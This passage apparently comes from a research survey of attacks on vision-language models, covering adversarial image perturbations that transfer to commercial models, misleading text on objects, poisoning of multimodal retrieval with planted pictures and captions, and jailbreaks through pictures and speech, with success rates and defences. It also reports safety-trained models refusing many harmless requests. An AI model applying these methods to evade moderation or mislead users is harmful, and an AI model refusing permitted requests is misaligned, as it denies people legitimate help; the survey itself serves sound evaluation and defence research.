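| Judge gpt-oss-20b, score above 0.5 | 49% |
| Judge gpt-oss-20b, score above 0.7 | 37% |
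| Judge Gemini 3.5 Flash, score above 0.5 | 36% |
| Judge Claude Sonnet 4.6, score above 0.5 | 26% |
| Target's keywords appear in the caption, strictest rule | 22% |
| Judge gpt-oss-20b, score above 0.8 | 19% |

The success rate of one attack on one model thus ranges from 19% to 83%, depending on the judge and threshold. Changing only the judge, at a threshold of 0.5, nearly halves the rate. The ranking of attacks varies less. The new method beat two earlier ones under all three judges and at every threshold, though one of the earlier methods did slightly better on keywords against Llama 4 Maverick. Such rates seem more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often a model would mislead someone.

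A similarity score of 0.5 means different things in different papers. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity with CLIP's text encoder instead of a judge. Its targeted attack had to raise the similarity between the answer and the target text above 0.8, and its untargeted attack had to lower the similarity between the answer and the original answer below 0.6. The target text was "Unknown", and the models' answers to unaltered pictures already scored between 0.37 and 0.52 against it, so 0.5 on this scale is roughly what two unrelated texts get. Kwak and colleagues' judge gives 0.5 to texts that share a subject.

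After the targeted attack, the average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.88. The averages lie just above the threshold because the method stops altering a picture once the picture crosses it. These are average similarities rather than success rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages in the table. A model that answers "Unknown" is useless to its user but gives them no false information, which is a milder failure than calling a clock a taxi.

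*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) avoids scoring open-ended answers by asking the model only whether a picture and a caption match. By this test, an existing attack called SGA succeeded in 65% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 91% on LLaVA-Mistral-7B. However, SGA alters both the picture and the caption. If the altered caption no longer fits the original picture, "no" is the right answer, but the test still counts it as a successful attack.

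Question answering is easier to score when the questions have short known answers. Kwak and colleagues tested their altered pictures on 100 questions from VQAv2, a standard test. Average accuracy across four models fell from 71% to 44%. They had designed the attack to change the description of the whole picture, and many answers were still correct.

### From open encoders to closed models

To attack a commercial model whose internals are secret, researchers usually compute the perturbation on open image encoders and send the resulting image to the closed model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many multimodal models use ready-made encoders such as CLIP. The attack can carry over because the target model may use the same encoder as the attacker, or a closely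 related one.

A perturbation can also carry over between encoders, probably because they have learned similar features. Developers train most encoders on large collections of pictures, often with captions, so each one needs features that separate clocks from taxis. If a perturbation adds something that several encoders treat as a sign of a taxi, another encoder may well treat it the same way. But each encoder also has its own quirks, and a perturbation calculated on a single encoder will exploit those too.

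In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in tracing the quirks mainly to the finest-grained part of the calculated changes, and they weakened that part. They calculated the changes using only CLIP encoders, but the attack also worked on open models with encoders from two other families, AIMv2 and SigLIP. Jia and colleagues used five open models at once and varied the brightness and colour of the picture during the calculation. Without these variations, average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Both results fit the explanation that attacks carry over when they rely on features that encoders share. Outsiders can't check this explanation directly on the commercial models because the developers don't disclose their encoders.

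An adversarial patch can appear to transfer to another model when that model is mostly just recognizing the object the patch depicts. Iablochnikov and Rogachev computed a small square patch that made one CLIP model label pictures as "cake". It worked on 81% of pictures with that model but on only 21% with a SigLIP model. The patch put "cake" among SigLIP's top five labels for 89% of pictures, but an ordinary sticker of a cake did the same for 88%.

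### Results on recent commercial models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five recent commercial models. They paired 1,000 source pictures with 1,000 target pictures and allowed changes of up to 16 steps. Each model described the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares three of the five models with earlier models that the researchers tested the same way.

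| Developer | Earlier model | Success | Newer model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The average was 66.7% for all five newer models and 75.0% for six earlier ones. The newer models may not be much more robust, however, because the researchers chose some of the attack's settings by testing them on the six earlier models, which gave the attack an advantage there. The five newer models were not used to choose settings, so their results are the cleaner test, though all five now have successors.

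Other comparisons between model generations are also mixed. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* found small GPT-5 series models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. In Kwak and colleagues' tests, success fell from 67% on GPT-4.1 to 41% on GPT-5 mini and 12% on GPT-5.6 Luna, but rose from 35% on Gemini 3 Pro to 43% on the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's models may have become harder to attack in this way, though some of the comparisons are between models of different sizes.

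Kwak and colleagues' 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna is far below the 55.7% that Jia and colleagues reported for the same model, with the same 16-step limit and almost the same threshold. Jia and colleagues used a different judge and a different attack, which used more open models. They also compared the caption with GPT-5.6 Luna's own description of the target picture, which probably makes a match in wording more likely, while Kwak and colleagues compared it with a text written by another model. The two papers don't show how much each difference contributed. The higher figure matters more to a developer who wants to know how exposed a model is, because an attacker can use the better method.

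Researchers usually call changes of this size imperceptible, which is an overstatement. Wang and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.89 between original and altered pictures at 8 steps and 0.75 at 16, where 1 means identical. In one example, the target was a cat sitting between a window and blinds. Claude 3.5 described a cat near a window, but it also called the picture a stylised or glitchy digital rendering with a distorted effect. The attack succeeded by the usual test, but the description would have given an attentive user a reason to look at the picture again.

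Most of these experiments send pictures to a model through an API, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from ordinary browser chats. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. When the attackers wanted a bird to be described as scissors, the models' descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These examples were selected, so they can't give a success rate, but they show that the websites' processing of uploaded pictures doesn't always remove the perturbation.

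### Compression, filtering and cameras

Pictures on the internet usually change before they reach a model, because websites shrink and recompress them and developers can deliberately add filters. Jia and colleagues measured the effect of several such treatments on 100 picture pairs for each of the six earlier commercial models. The average attack success rate was 85.5% with no treatment, 80.3% after JPEG compression, 77.8% after a reduction in colour depth, and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The strongest treatment, a trained network that tries to restore the original picture, reduced the rate to 58.7%.

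The reduced colour depth left 16 levels for each colour value instead of 256, so the levels were 17 steps apart. A change of 16 steps will nearly always move a value to the next level, whereas a change of 4 steps usually won't. This helps to explain why the treatment did so little against the strong perturbations in these tests. Treatments like this are probably more effective against faint ones.

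Attackers can also prepare for defences, so a defence that looks good against existing attacks may do worse once attackers know about it. In Kwak and colleagues' tests on four models, the average attack success rate fell from 48% to 46% after compression and to 41% after blurring. A defence called DPS, which draws on what a model perceives in parts of the picture, cut it to 24%. The researchers then computed new perturbations that had to work on randomly transformed copies of each picture. The success rate rose to 53% after compression, 51% after blurring and 37% under DPS.

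The effect of resizing is harder to judge because most of these studies start with pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a phone's photographs. Attack methods often apply random cropping and resizing while computing the perturbation, which should help it survive some resizing.

Attacks are harder with a printed picture in front of a camera, because the printer has to reproduce small colour differences and the camera adds blur and changes in lighting and viewing angle. Ai and colleagues tried random rotation on their patches, and the similarity to the target text fell only slightly, for example from 0.86 to 0.83 when BLIP-2 classified pictures. But rotating a digital picture distorts it much less than photographing a print from the side. The high success rates above are for digital files, so they are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work through a camera in a street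 or shop.

### Misleading words on objects

Writing works much better in front of a camera, because people make it to be read from a distance and at an angle. The typographic attack, such as a sticky note reading "taxi" beside a clock, dates from demonstrations on CLIP in 2021. *QuISE* (2026) summarises later work. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked the weakness to the way CLIP's image encoder entangles written words with visual concepts, so that it represents the word "taxi" and a picture of a taxi in partly the same way.

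Iablochnikov and Rogachev's results fit this account. Their plain written label "cake" changed CLIP's answer for 19% of pictures when it covered a tenth of the picture, and for 83% when it covered six tenths. Their computed patches often contained recognisable parts of the target label, even though the calculation started from individual pixels with no instruction to write anything. It produced something like writing because that changed the encoder's output most.

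Later attacks used more carefully chosen words. Qraitem and colleagues had a vision-language model itself write misleading text to suit the picture. SceneTAP, by Cao and colleagues, uses a language model to plan the wording and position of the text so that it looks natural in the scene. A shop sign naming the wrong trade, for example, arouses less suspicion than a sticky note on a clock. According to *Not What You Asked For*, SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even in physical surroundings.

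The strongest chat models in the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues coped fairly well with plain notes, but those results don't show how their successors would handle text designed to suit the scene. The weakness has not gone away in general. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) explains that many recent models still use encoders trained in CLIP's way. It identifies the parts of the encoder that carry an unusually large amount of information about words and intervenes there without retraining the model. This substantially improved several recent models' answers to questions about pictures with misleading text, so the text must still have been reducing their accuracy.

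*QuISE* proposes editing the content of the picture that is irrelevant to the user's question, a defence that leaves the model able to read. If someone asks what object is on the desk, the note can be removed, but if they ask what the note says, it has to stay. This rule seems sensible, although some questions need both the object and the writing. A note can also contain an instruction instead of a false label, which the later section on prompt injection covers.

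### The harm in a wrong label

A wrong label does damage by itself when something depends on it and nobody looks at the picture. Content moderation, which Wang and colleagues list among the critical uses of vision-language models, is an example. Suppose an online marketplace bans knives and uses a model to check sellers' photographs. A seller who gets the model to label a knife as a spoon has achieved his goal. If the label changes from "knife" to "dagger" instead, the attack succeeds by the untargeted test, but the marketplace still removes the listing.

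This seller's goal lies between the two standard goals, because any permitted label will do. For the same set of altered pictures, his success rate can't be higher than the untargeted rate, and it will usually be higher than the rate for "spoon" alone. Studies that report only the two standard rates therefore leave a wide range of possible values for his. He can also see whether his listing stays up and try again, so a 12% chance of success per photograph becomes a 47% chance of at least one success in five independent tries.

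In medical imaging, only two labels may matter, so an untargeted attack, which is easier than a targeted one, can produce the same harmful error. Labelling a scan of a tumour "no tumour" could delay the patient's treatment. But the attacker would first need to alter the scan, either by getting into a hospital's files or by controlling what an insurer receives. A radiologist who examined the altered scan would probably still see the tumour, because the attacker designs the perturbation so that people don't notice it. The danger is greater if the hospital uses the model to decide which scans a radiologist sees.

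*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* includes an altered photograph of a military tank that an open model called an ambulance. An analyst looking at the photograph would spot the mistake, but one searching ten thousand written descriptions for the word "tank" would never open it. Blind people who use these models to describe their surroundings are in a worse position because they can't check the description against the picture.

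## Failed and hijacked retrieval

A wrong label can make a search fail, as when the analyst searches for "tank" and never sees the mislabeled photograph. An attacker can also make a search fail without getting any model to describe a picture wrongly.

The search systems described earlier rank stored items by their similarity to the query and return the nearest k, where the developer sets k. The usual score is recall at k, the share of queries for which at least one of the k returned items is right. The task determines which items count as right. *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as right if it contains the answer to the user's question.

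An attack on this ranking can aim at suppression, which means that the right item drops out of the top k, or at promotion, which means that the attacker's item gets in. Suppose a shopper types "brass desk lamp" into a marketplace that holds five photographs and shows the top two. The lamp seller's painted lamp is one of the five. The table gives invented similarities to the query before any attack, after a suppression attack and after a promotion attack:

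| Photograph | Before | Suppression | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass desk lamp (the right item) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Brass floor lamp | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Brass candlestick | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Painted desk lamp (the seller's) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Copper kettle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

After suppression, the shopper sees a floor lamp and a candlestick, and recall at 2 for this query falls from 1 to 0. After promotion, the painted lamp appears in second place, but the brass lamp is still first. Recall at 2 stays at 1, so a researcher who measured only recall would miss the attack. If the seller can't alter her rival's photograph, she can still push it out of the top two by promotion, but she needs two pictures that score above 0.31.

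Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, measured suppression and promotion separately by planting false captions beside unchanged images. On WebQA, a set of questions about web images, a CLIP-based system that returned two items retrieved the planted entry for 89.1% of questions, while recall of the right item fell only from 66.1% to 52.8%. On a second set, MultimodalQA, the system returned one item, so it could retrieve a planted entry only by displacing another item. It retrieved the planted entry for 40.4% of questions, and recall fell by almost the same amount, from 96.5% to 57.4%.

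### Search between pictures and captions

Most attacks on image-text search aim to suppress the right match. Researchers usually test them on Flickr30K and MSCOCO, two collections of photographs with human-written captions. The Flickr30K test in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) uses 1,000 photographs with five captions each. Searches run from a picture to its captions and from a caption to its picture. Attack success at rank 1 is the share of searches in which the attack pushes the right match out of first place. Abbreviations for the two search directions vary, so "TR" means picture-to-caption search in some papers and caption-to-picture search in others.

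The attacker typically alters both the picture and the caption. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) perturb the picture to make it less similar to its own captions and more similar to other pictures' captions. They also replace words in the caption with the close substitutes that most weaken its match with the whole picture and with five crops of it. *On Success and Simplicity* first drops words that match little in the picture, such as "owner" in a caption about a dog playing with a ball, because pushing the picture away from them wastes effort.

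Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, report results on Flickr30K for four models, with changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. ALBEF and TCL mix picture and text inside the model. The two versions of CLIP keep separate encoders, and differ in whether the image encoder is a transformer or an older convolutional network. These are some of the results for their strongest attack:

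| Attack computed on | Model attacked | Picture to caption | Caption to picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 99.9% | 100% |
| ALBEF | TCL | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| ALBEF | CLIP, transformer | 60.3% | 67.0% |
| CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| CLIP, transformer | ALBEF | 42.3% | 54.9% |
| CLIP, convolutional | ALBEF | 30.8% | 45.0% |

The attack hardly ever fails when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. It also transfers well between ALBEF and TCL, which have similar designs, but much less well from CLIP to ALBEF. A basic perturbation computed on the transformer version of CLIP succeeded against ALBEF in only 3.1% of picture-to-caption searches, though attackers have since improved on that. The pattern doesn't seem limited to Flickr30K. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reached 100% success against the transformer version of CLIP on both Flickr30K and MSCOCO with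 full knowledge of the model, and *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) found the same pattern of transfer on both datasets.

These rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary search engine. In a caption-to-picture search, the caption is the user's query, so an attacker can change a word in it only by editing what the user types. Losing first place also matters little if the right picture moves to second on a page of ten. To succeed at rank 10, an attack must push the picture out of the top ten, so that success rate can't be higher than the rate at rank 1. The four models are also several years old, and the results may not carry over to current embedding models.

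### One item for many queries

A seller would rather have one photograph that appears in every shopper's results than a separate one for each query. Whether one photograph can do this depends on how the queries' vectors are spread. If all vectors have length 1, an item's average similarity to a group of queries is highest when its vector points in the same direction as the average of theirs. If n queries are at right angles to one another, that item has a similarity of 1/√n to each, which is 0.5 for 4 queries, about 0.32 for 10 and 0.1 for 100.

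A similarity of 0.32 would have beaten the brass lamp, which came first with 0.31. If genuine matches score at about that level, a single item could outrank the right answer to each of ten unrelated queries. Real queries usually point in partly similar directions, so one item could do this for more than ten of them. An item that is among the nearest neighbours of a large share of all queries is called a hub. However, the calculation shows only where a hub would have to lie, and a small perturbation may not be enough to move a picture's vector that far.

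Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, tested a limited version of this idea. They grouped questions with similar vectors, averaged each group, and altered three pictures per group so that their vectors lay near the average. They added the 75 altered pictures for 25 groups to a collection of 481,782 records. By a strict test explained below, the attack succeeded on 51.6% of the relevant questions, compared with 77.6% when they computed new pictures for every question. Sharing pictures therefore reduced successes by about a third but took much less work.

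Each picture in that experiment had to work for only one group of related questions, so the result is weak evidence about hubs for all queries. Luo and colleagues describe a more ambitious attack by Ha and colleagues, MM-PoisonRAG, one version of which plants a single irrelevant entry meant to work against every query.

### Changing the answer as well as the search

In retrieval-augmented generation, the attacker must get the system to fetch the planted item, and the item must then change the answer. These goals can conflict, because an edit that makes a picture more misleading may also make it a weaker match for the query.

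*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the conflict by starting from a genuine picture that answers the question and using an image editor to change only the relevant detail. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, only the feet need to change. A model captioning the edited picture will probably describe the rooster and its surroundings, so the caption remains harmless and the picture still ranks well. When the question then directs the answering model to the feet, the model receives false evidence.

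They planted one such picture per question in collections of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs from COCO or Flickr30K. Some systems searched automatically written captions, and others compared the question with the pictures directly in a shared embedding space. Each system passed only its top picture to the answering model. End-to-end success required both that the planted picture came first and that the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. At 30,000 items, the results were:

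| Search method | Collection | Planted picture came first | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 40.2–58.9% |
| Captions | Flickr30K | 67.0–88.0% | 47.1–65.4% |
| Shared embedding space | COCO | 66.8–84.1% | 45.6–61.2% |
| Shared embedding space | Flickr30K | 70.9–87.7% | 48.1–63.9% |

The ranges cover nine captioning models or three retrievers, and the end-to-end figures also cover six answering models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Liang and colleagues skipped the search and gave the answering models the edited picture, the models returned the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. That explains most of the gap between the two columns, since 70% of 84% is about 59%.

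Models were only modestly less likely to be misled on questions they had answered correctly without any picture. On those questions, the edited picture still led them to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases. The kind of edit made more difference. Colour changes worked 87% of the time and changes to the number of objects 58%, perhaps because models identify colours more reliably than they count objects.

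All of these rates cover only the 4,416 of 6,046 questions (73%) for which the editing process made usable pictures. Counting the other questions as failed attacks would lower the end-to-end range from 40%–65% to roughly 29%–48%, although an attacker could retry the failed edits. One model, Gemma 4, chose the wrong answers, planned the edits, checked the pictures and judged the final answers, so any weakness it has could affect every stage. The collections probably also made the edited pictures easier to retrieve, because an edited picture of a rare bird, for example, has fewer close competitors among everyday photographs than in a collection about birds.

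### Counting a success only when both events happen

Ju and colleagues instead start from pictures unrelated to the question and perturb them so that their vectors move close to the question's vector. The system then captions the pictures as usual, and the captions are mostly accurate. The planted records take up places that useful evidence would have filled, and the model does badly without it, though the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer it gives. This works on questions that an edited picture can't easily address, such as when a bridge was built. Ju and colleagues count 801 of their 1,000 questions as non-visual in this way.

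A question is eligible for their test only if the model answers it wrongly without retrieval and correctly with the clean collection, which suggests that retrieval made the difference. The attack succeeds if at least one planted record is among the three returned and the answer is wrong. The average success rate of 77.6% is therefore a share of eligible questions, which can be few. In one combination of models, 252 of 1,000 questions were eligible and the attack succeeded on 236. In another, only 35 were eligible and it succeeded on 24.

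Average accuracy over all questions fell from 30.4% to 17.2%. Without retrieval it was 17.4%, so the poisoned collection was about as useful as no collection. The 77.6% figure for the same attack better measures how often it removes the benefit of retrieval, while the fall of 13 percentage points better measures how many more wrong answers a user would get.

Measuring retrieval alone would have been misleading. In one set-up, where the system compared only pictures, a planted record reached the top three for every question, whether the attacker planted one picture or three. But the attack succeeded on 22.8% of eligible questions with one planted picture and 95.2% with three. A single planted record left two places for genuine evidence, which was usually enough for a correct answer.

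Counting only answers can also mislead. Edemacu and Shokri counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the planted caption, whether or not the system had fetched that caption. With the retriever SigLIP on WebQA, the system fetched the planted entry for 11.4% of questions, but the attack was counted as successful on 25.4%. In many of those cases, the model apparently never received the caption. A short answer can match by chance. For example, if the false caption describes a white bird with a red beak, a model that answers "white" to any question about the bird counts as a success for the attack. A test that required both retrieval and a matching answer would exclude these cases.

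Luo and colleagues' attack leaves the collection alone and perturbs only the picture that the user submits with a question, by up to 8 steps per colour value. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, recall at 5 fell from 74.6% to 31.8% for a version of CLIP fine-tuned for this kind of search, and the answer score of the model BLIP-2 fell from 41.3% to 28.8%. Luo and colleagues report these falls as success rates of 57% and 30%, but the rates are relative declines in two averages. The results are harder to interpret because the study doesn't use a joint test to show how many questions lost both the evidence and the right answer.

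The answer score also fell for two reasons, because the attack worsens the search results and gives the answering model a perturbed picture. To separate these effects, Luo and colleagues reused an earlier perturbation, which lowered the score to 35.5% but left recall almost unchanged at 72.7%. The altered picture, rather than bad search results, could therefore account for nearly half of the fall. With LLaVA as the answering model, the score fell less, from 63.3% to 54.2%, possibly because LLaVA could answer more of the questions without the search results.

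### How much the defences helped

A larger collection contains more items that can outrank the planted one. In Liang and colleagues' tests with CLIP on COCO photographs, the planted picture ranked first for 88.7% of questions among 1,000 items, 74.6% among 10,000 and 66.8% among 30,000. But size helps much less against an item whose vector the attacker has computed to score higher than the best genuine match. Ju and colleagues' pictures succeeded in a collection 16 times as large.

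*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for text. It tested planted documents that carry instructions, which the later section on prompt injection covers. In 11 collections, natural queries never retrieved ordinary versions of these documents, whatever the size of the collection. When the documents had a short computed prefix, the queries retrieved them nearly every time, even among millions of documents.

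Rewording a question once gives little protection, since a paraphrase has nearly the same vector. With CLIP, Edemacu and Shokri's planted captions reached the top two results for 89.3% of reworded WebQA questions, compared with 89.1% of the originals. Searching with several versions of the question works better. Ju and colleagues combined the rankings from the original question and three rewordings, which lowered the attack's average success rate from 77.6% to 60.1%. Accuracy with a clean collection stayed at about 31%, so the main drawback was the extra searches. All four searches used the same user picture, which may be why the attack still worked so often.

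Further training of the retriever also gave partial protection. Without it, Luo and colleagues' attack cut CLIP's recall at 5 on OK-VQA from 50.6% to 14.0%. The retrained version lost more percentage points under the same attack but still found the right evidence more than twice as often as the original. The training seems to have helped most against an older, simpler attack that was not designed to overcome it. Under that attack, recall was 56.9% with the training and 12.8% without it.

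When Liang and colleagues gave the answering model the top three pictures instead of only the top one, the rate of the attacker's answer fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. They also tried filters. A forged-image detector blocked 3.9% of the edited pictures, and a check of the automatic captions blocked 22.8%. The caption check worked much better against earlier attacks that put the false claim in text. It has almost nothing to detect when an edited picture's caption doesn't mention the false detail.

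### What the attacker needs to reach

Many attackers could realistically add an item to a collection. Anyone can publish a picture on the web or list a product in a marketplace, and some archives let volunteers write captions. A company that answers questions only from its own manuals is much less exposed.

Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who adds one picture, controls no text and knows nothing about the models, but must guess the question. Guessing correctly is plausible for common questions and less so for unusual ones. Chang and colleagues similarly assume an attacker who adds one document and can't see the rest of the collection, but theirs can also send text to the embedding model and read the resulting vectors, a service many companies sell to anyone.

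Ju and colleagues assume much more. Their attacker knows the internals of the retriever's image encoder and of the captioning model. In the stronger version, the attacker also knows the exact question and picture the user will submit. The calculation also uses the best score in the clean collection as a target, which an outsider might have to estimate. Access to the encoder is realistic if a developer uses a published model unchanged. The attack rarely works if the developer uses a different retriever from the one the attacker planned for. Planted pictures computed for one retriever reached the top three results of another in only 3% of cases.

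The suppression attacks on image-text search transferred between models far better than the promotion attacks did. The experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast makes sense. Almost any disturbance can knock an item out of first place, while a promoted item has to end up near one particular query. Suppression is therefore similar to an untargeted attack on a label, and promotion to a targeted one.

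Luo and colleagues' assumptions are the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. Their attacker knows the retriever's internals and can change the user's picture before the system receives it. The attacker could make that change if the user downloaded the picture from the attacker's website. The attack also needs the retriever and the answering model to receive differently perturbed copies of the picture, which an outsider who supplies a single file normally can't arrange.

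## Harmful generated content and jailbreaks

Some attackers want output that hurts someone, such as instructions for a weapon or a forged photograph. Developers forbid most output of this kind, but harm is a property of the output, while a jailbreak is the breaking of a developer's rule. That gives four combinations:

| | The model breaks a rule | The model breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful output** | A user disguises a request for a fraudulent email, and the model writes a convincing one | A child asks a voice assistant how to use a power drill, and it explains |
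| **Harmless or useless output** | A user gets a model to answer a maths question that its developer told it to refuse, and the answer is wrong | A user asks for a fraudulent email, and the model explains how to recognise one |

Whether a jailbreak has occurred depends on the developer's written rules. If the developer adds a rule against explaining power tools to children, explaining a drill to a child becomes a violation, but the child is in the same danger as before. Harm depends on who receives the output and what they do with it, so an adult who owns a drill can use the same explanation safely.

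### The jailbreak objective

Jain and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a probability. If X is the input, d the attacker's change to it and F the model, the attacker's task is to:

- choose d to make P(F(X + d) contains forbidden content) as large as possible, with the size of d at most ε.

The objective is a probability because a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Thousands of wordings could contain the forbidden content, so the attacker doesn't need one exact output. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower objective, the probability that the model gives one output chosen in advance. This is easier to calculate but leaves out every other wording that would serve the attacker equally well.

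In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) instead maximise the average harm score of the output. They limit how toxic the input may look, rather than how much the attacker may change it, because a filter would probably stop an openly toxic request.

The two objectives can rank attacks differently. Suppose a judge scores harm from 0 to 10. One attack gets a 10 in 30% of attempts, another gets a 4 in 75%, and both get 0 otherwise, so both average 3. If success requires a score of at least 4, the first attack succeeds 30% of the time and the second 75%. If it requires at least 5, the second never succeeds.

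### Why pictures and sound can weaken refusals

Developers usually build a vision-language model around a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests in text. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, summarise studies in which the combined model complied with harmful requests more readily than the language model inside it. Training a model to answer questions about pictures seems to remove some of its refusals, although a little more safety training can restore them. Other studies they cite found that the internal vectors a model produces from a picture lie outside the region where the language model's safety mechanism responds, so the model may not refuse harmful content in a picture even if it would refuse the same content in words.

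Safety checks can also fail when the meaning of a request is split between a picture and a sentence that each look harmless. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user who feels extremely cold asks for the warmest spot to put their hands completely in, and attaches a picture of a fire. A filter that checks only the question or only the picture would miss the danger. To answer safely, the model has to infer that the warmest spot would burn the user.

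This example comes from SIUO, a set of tests in which the text and the picture are each safe alone but can lead to an unsafe answer together. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes SIUO as covering topics including self-harm, crime, privacy and discrimination. It also describes other tests in which the text, the picture or both are openly unsafe. The distinction is important because a model can refuse an openly harmful question without understanding the picture.

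Small open models do badly on SIUO without special training. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered safely in 26.3% of cases and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 13.2%. After training on 1,400 examples that the researchers generated, the rates rose to 69.5% and 73.7%, but the models also refused 6% to 7% of harmless requests, up from 0.2%. A far more elaborate training method brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 61.1%, but the model then refused 42.3% of harmless requests, which a test using only harmful examples would not have shown.

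Misperceiving the pictures explains only a small part of these failures. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three open models on 60 pairs of a safe and an unsafe picture, asking separately what the pictures contained and whether they were safe. Qwen2.5-VL perceived both pictures correctly in 51 pairs but gave both correct safety verdicts in only 28. InternVL3 judged 39 of the unsafe pictures to be safe, including 30 that it had perceived correctly. Gemma-3 missed only 15 unsafe pictures but judged 22 safe ones to be unsafe. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) similarly found that models could usually identify the relevant evidence in the picture and in the text but failed to combine it into the harmful meaning.

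### The same request in text, pictures, speech and video

If pictures and sound weakened refusals by themselves, models should comply more often when a user shows or speaks a harmful request instead of typing it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested this with 200 harmful requests from two standard collections. They turned each typed request into a picture of the text, synthetic speech, and a video that combined the two, and sent it in every form that each model accepted. The refusal rates were:

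| Model | Text | Picture | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% |

The models other than GPT-4o refused about as often whatever form the request took. GPT-4o's 71% refusal rate leaves out empty and unusable replies, and none of its valid replies to the pictures fully complied, so the rate doesn't mean that it complied with the other 29% of requests.

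Every picture and recording in this test contained the whole request in words, so a model that can read or transcribe those words can treat them much as it would treat typed text. This may be why the results seem to conflict with the idea that safety training carries over badly from text to images and audio. The test provides little evidence about harm that a transcript would not capture.

### Speech and what only the voice reveals

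In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with speech. When the harm was in the words, the models refused spoken requests about as often as typed ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often, 92.1% of the time for clear speech compared with 82.5% for English text. The researchers then took requests that would be harmless from an adult in a quiet room and changed only the sound, for instance by replacing an adult's voice with a child's or making steady speech slurred.

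For each reply, a judge recorded whether the model had shown awareness of the risk, either by refusing or by giving a warning. The table compares two of the audio models with a reference, for which the researchers wrote the missing fact into the text ("The speaker is a child") and took the safest result from three text models:

| Risk audible in the recording | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Fact stated in text |
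|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 0% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| The speaker's speech is slurred | 2.7% | 76.1% | 100% |
| A child is audible in the background | 0% | 42.5% | 99.5% |

GPT-4o-Audio explained the power drill and every other adult task to the child without comment. The stronger models usually answered correctly when the researchers asked directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, so they could often distinguish the two but didn't use that information when responding to the tasks. Synthetic voices don't seem to explain the result either, since average awareness of background risks and of emotion rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points with human recordings of the same scripts.

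The scoring was strict, because a cautious reply earned no credit unless it mentioned the child or whatever else was audible. But a reminder at the start of every test that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter made the test easier, and an ordinary user wouldn't give one. On balance, for a child's voice, the gap of about 50 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and the written reference is too large to be explained by the scoring.

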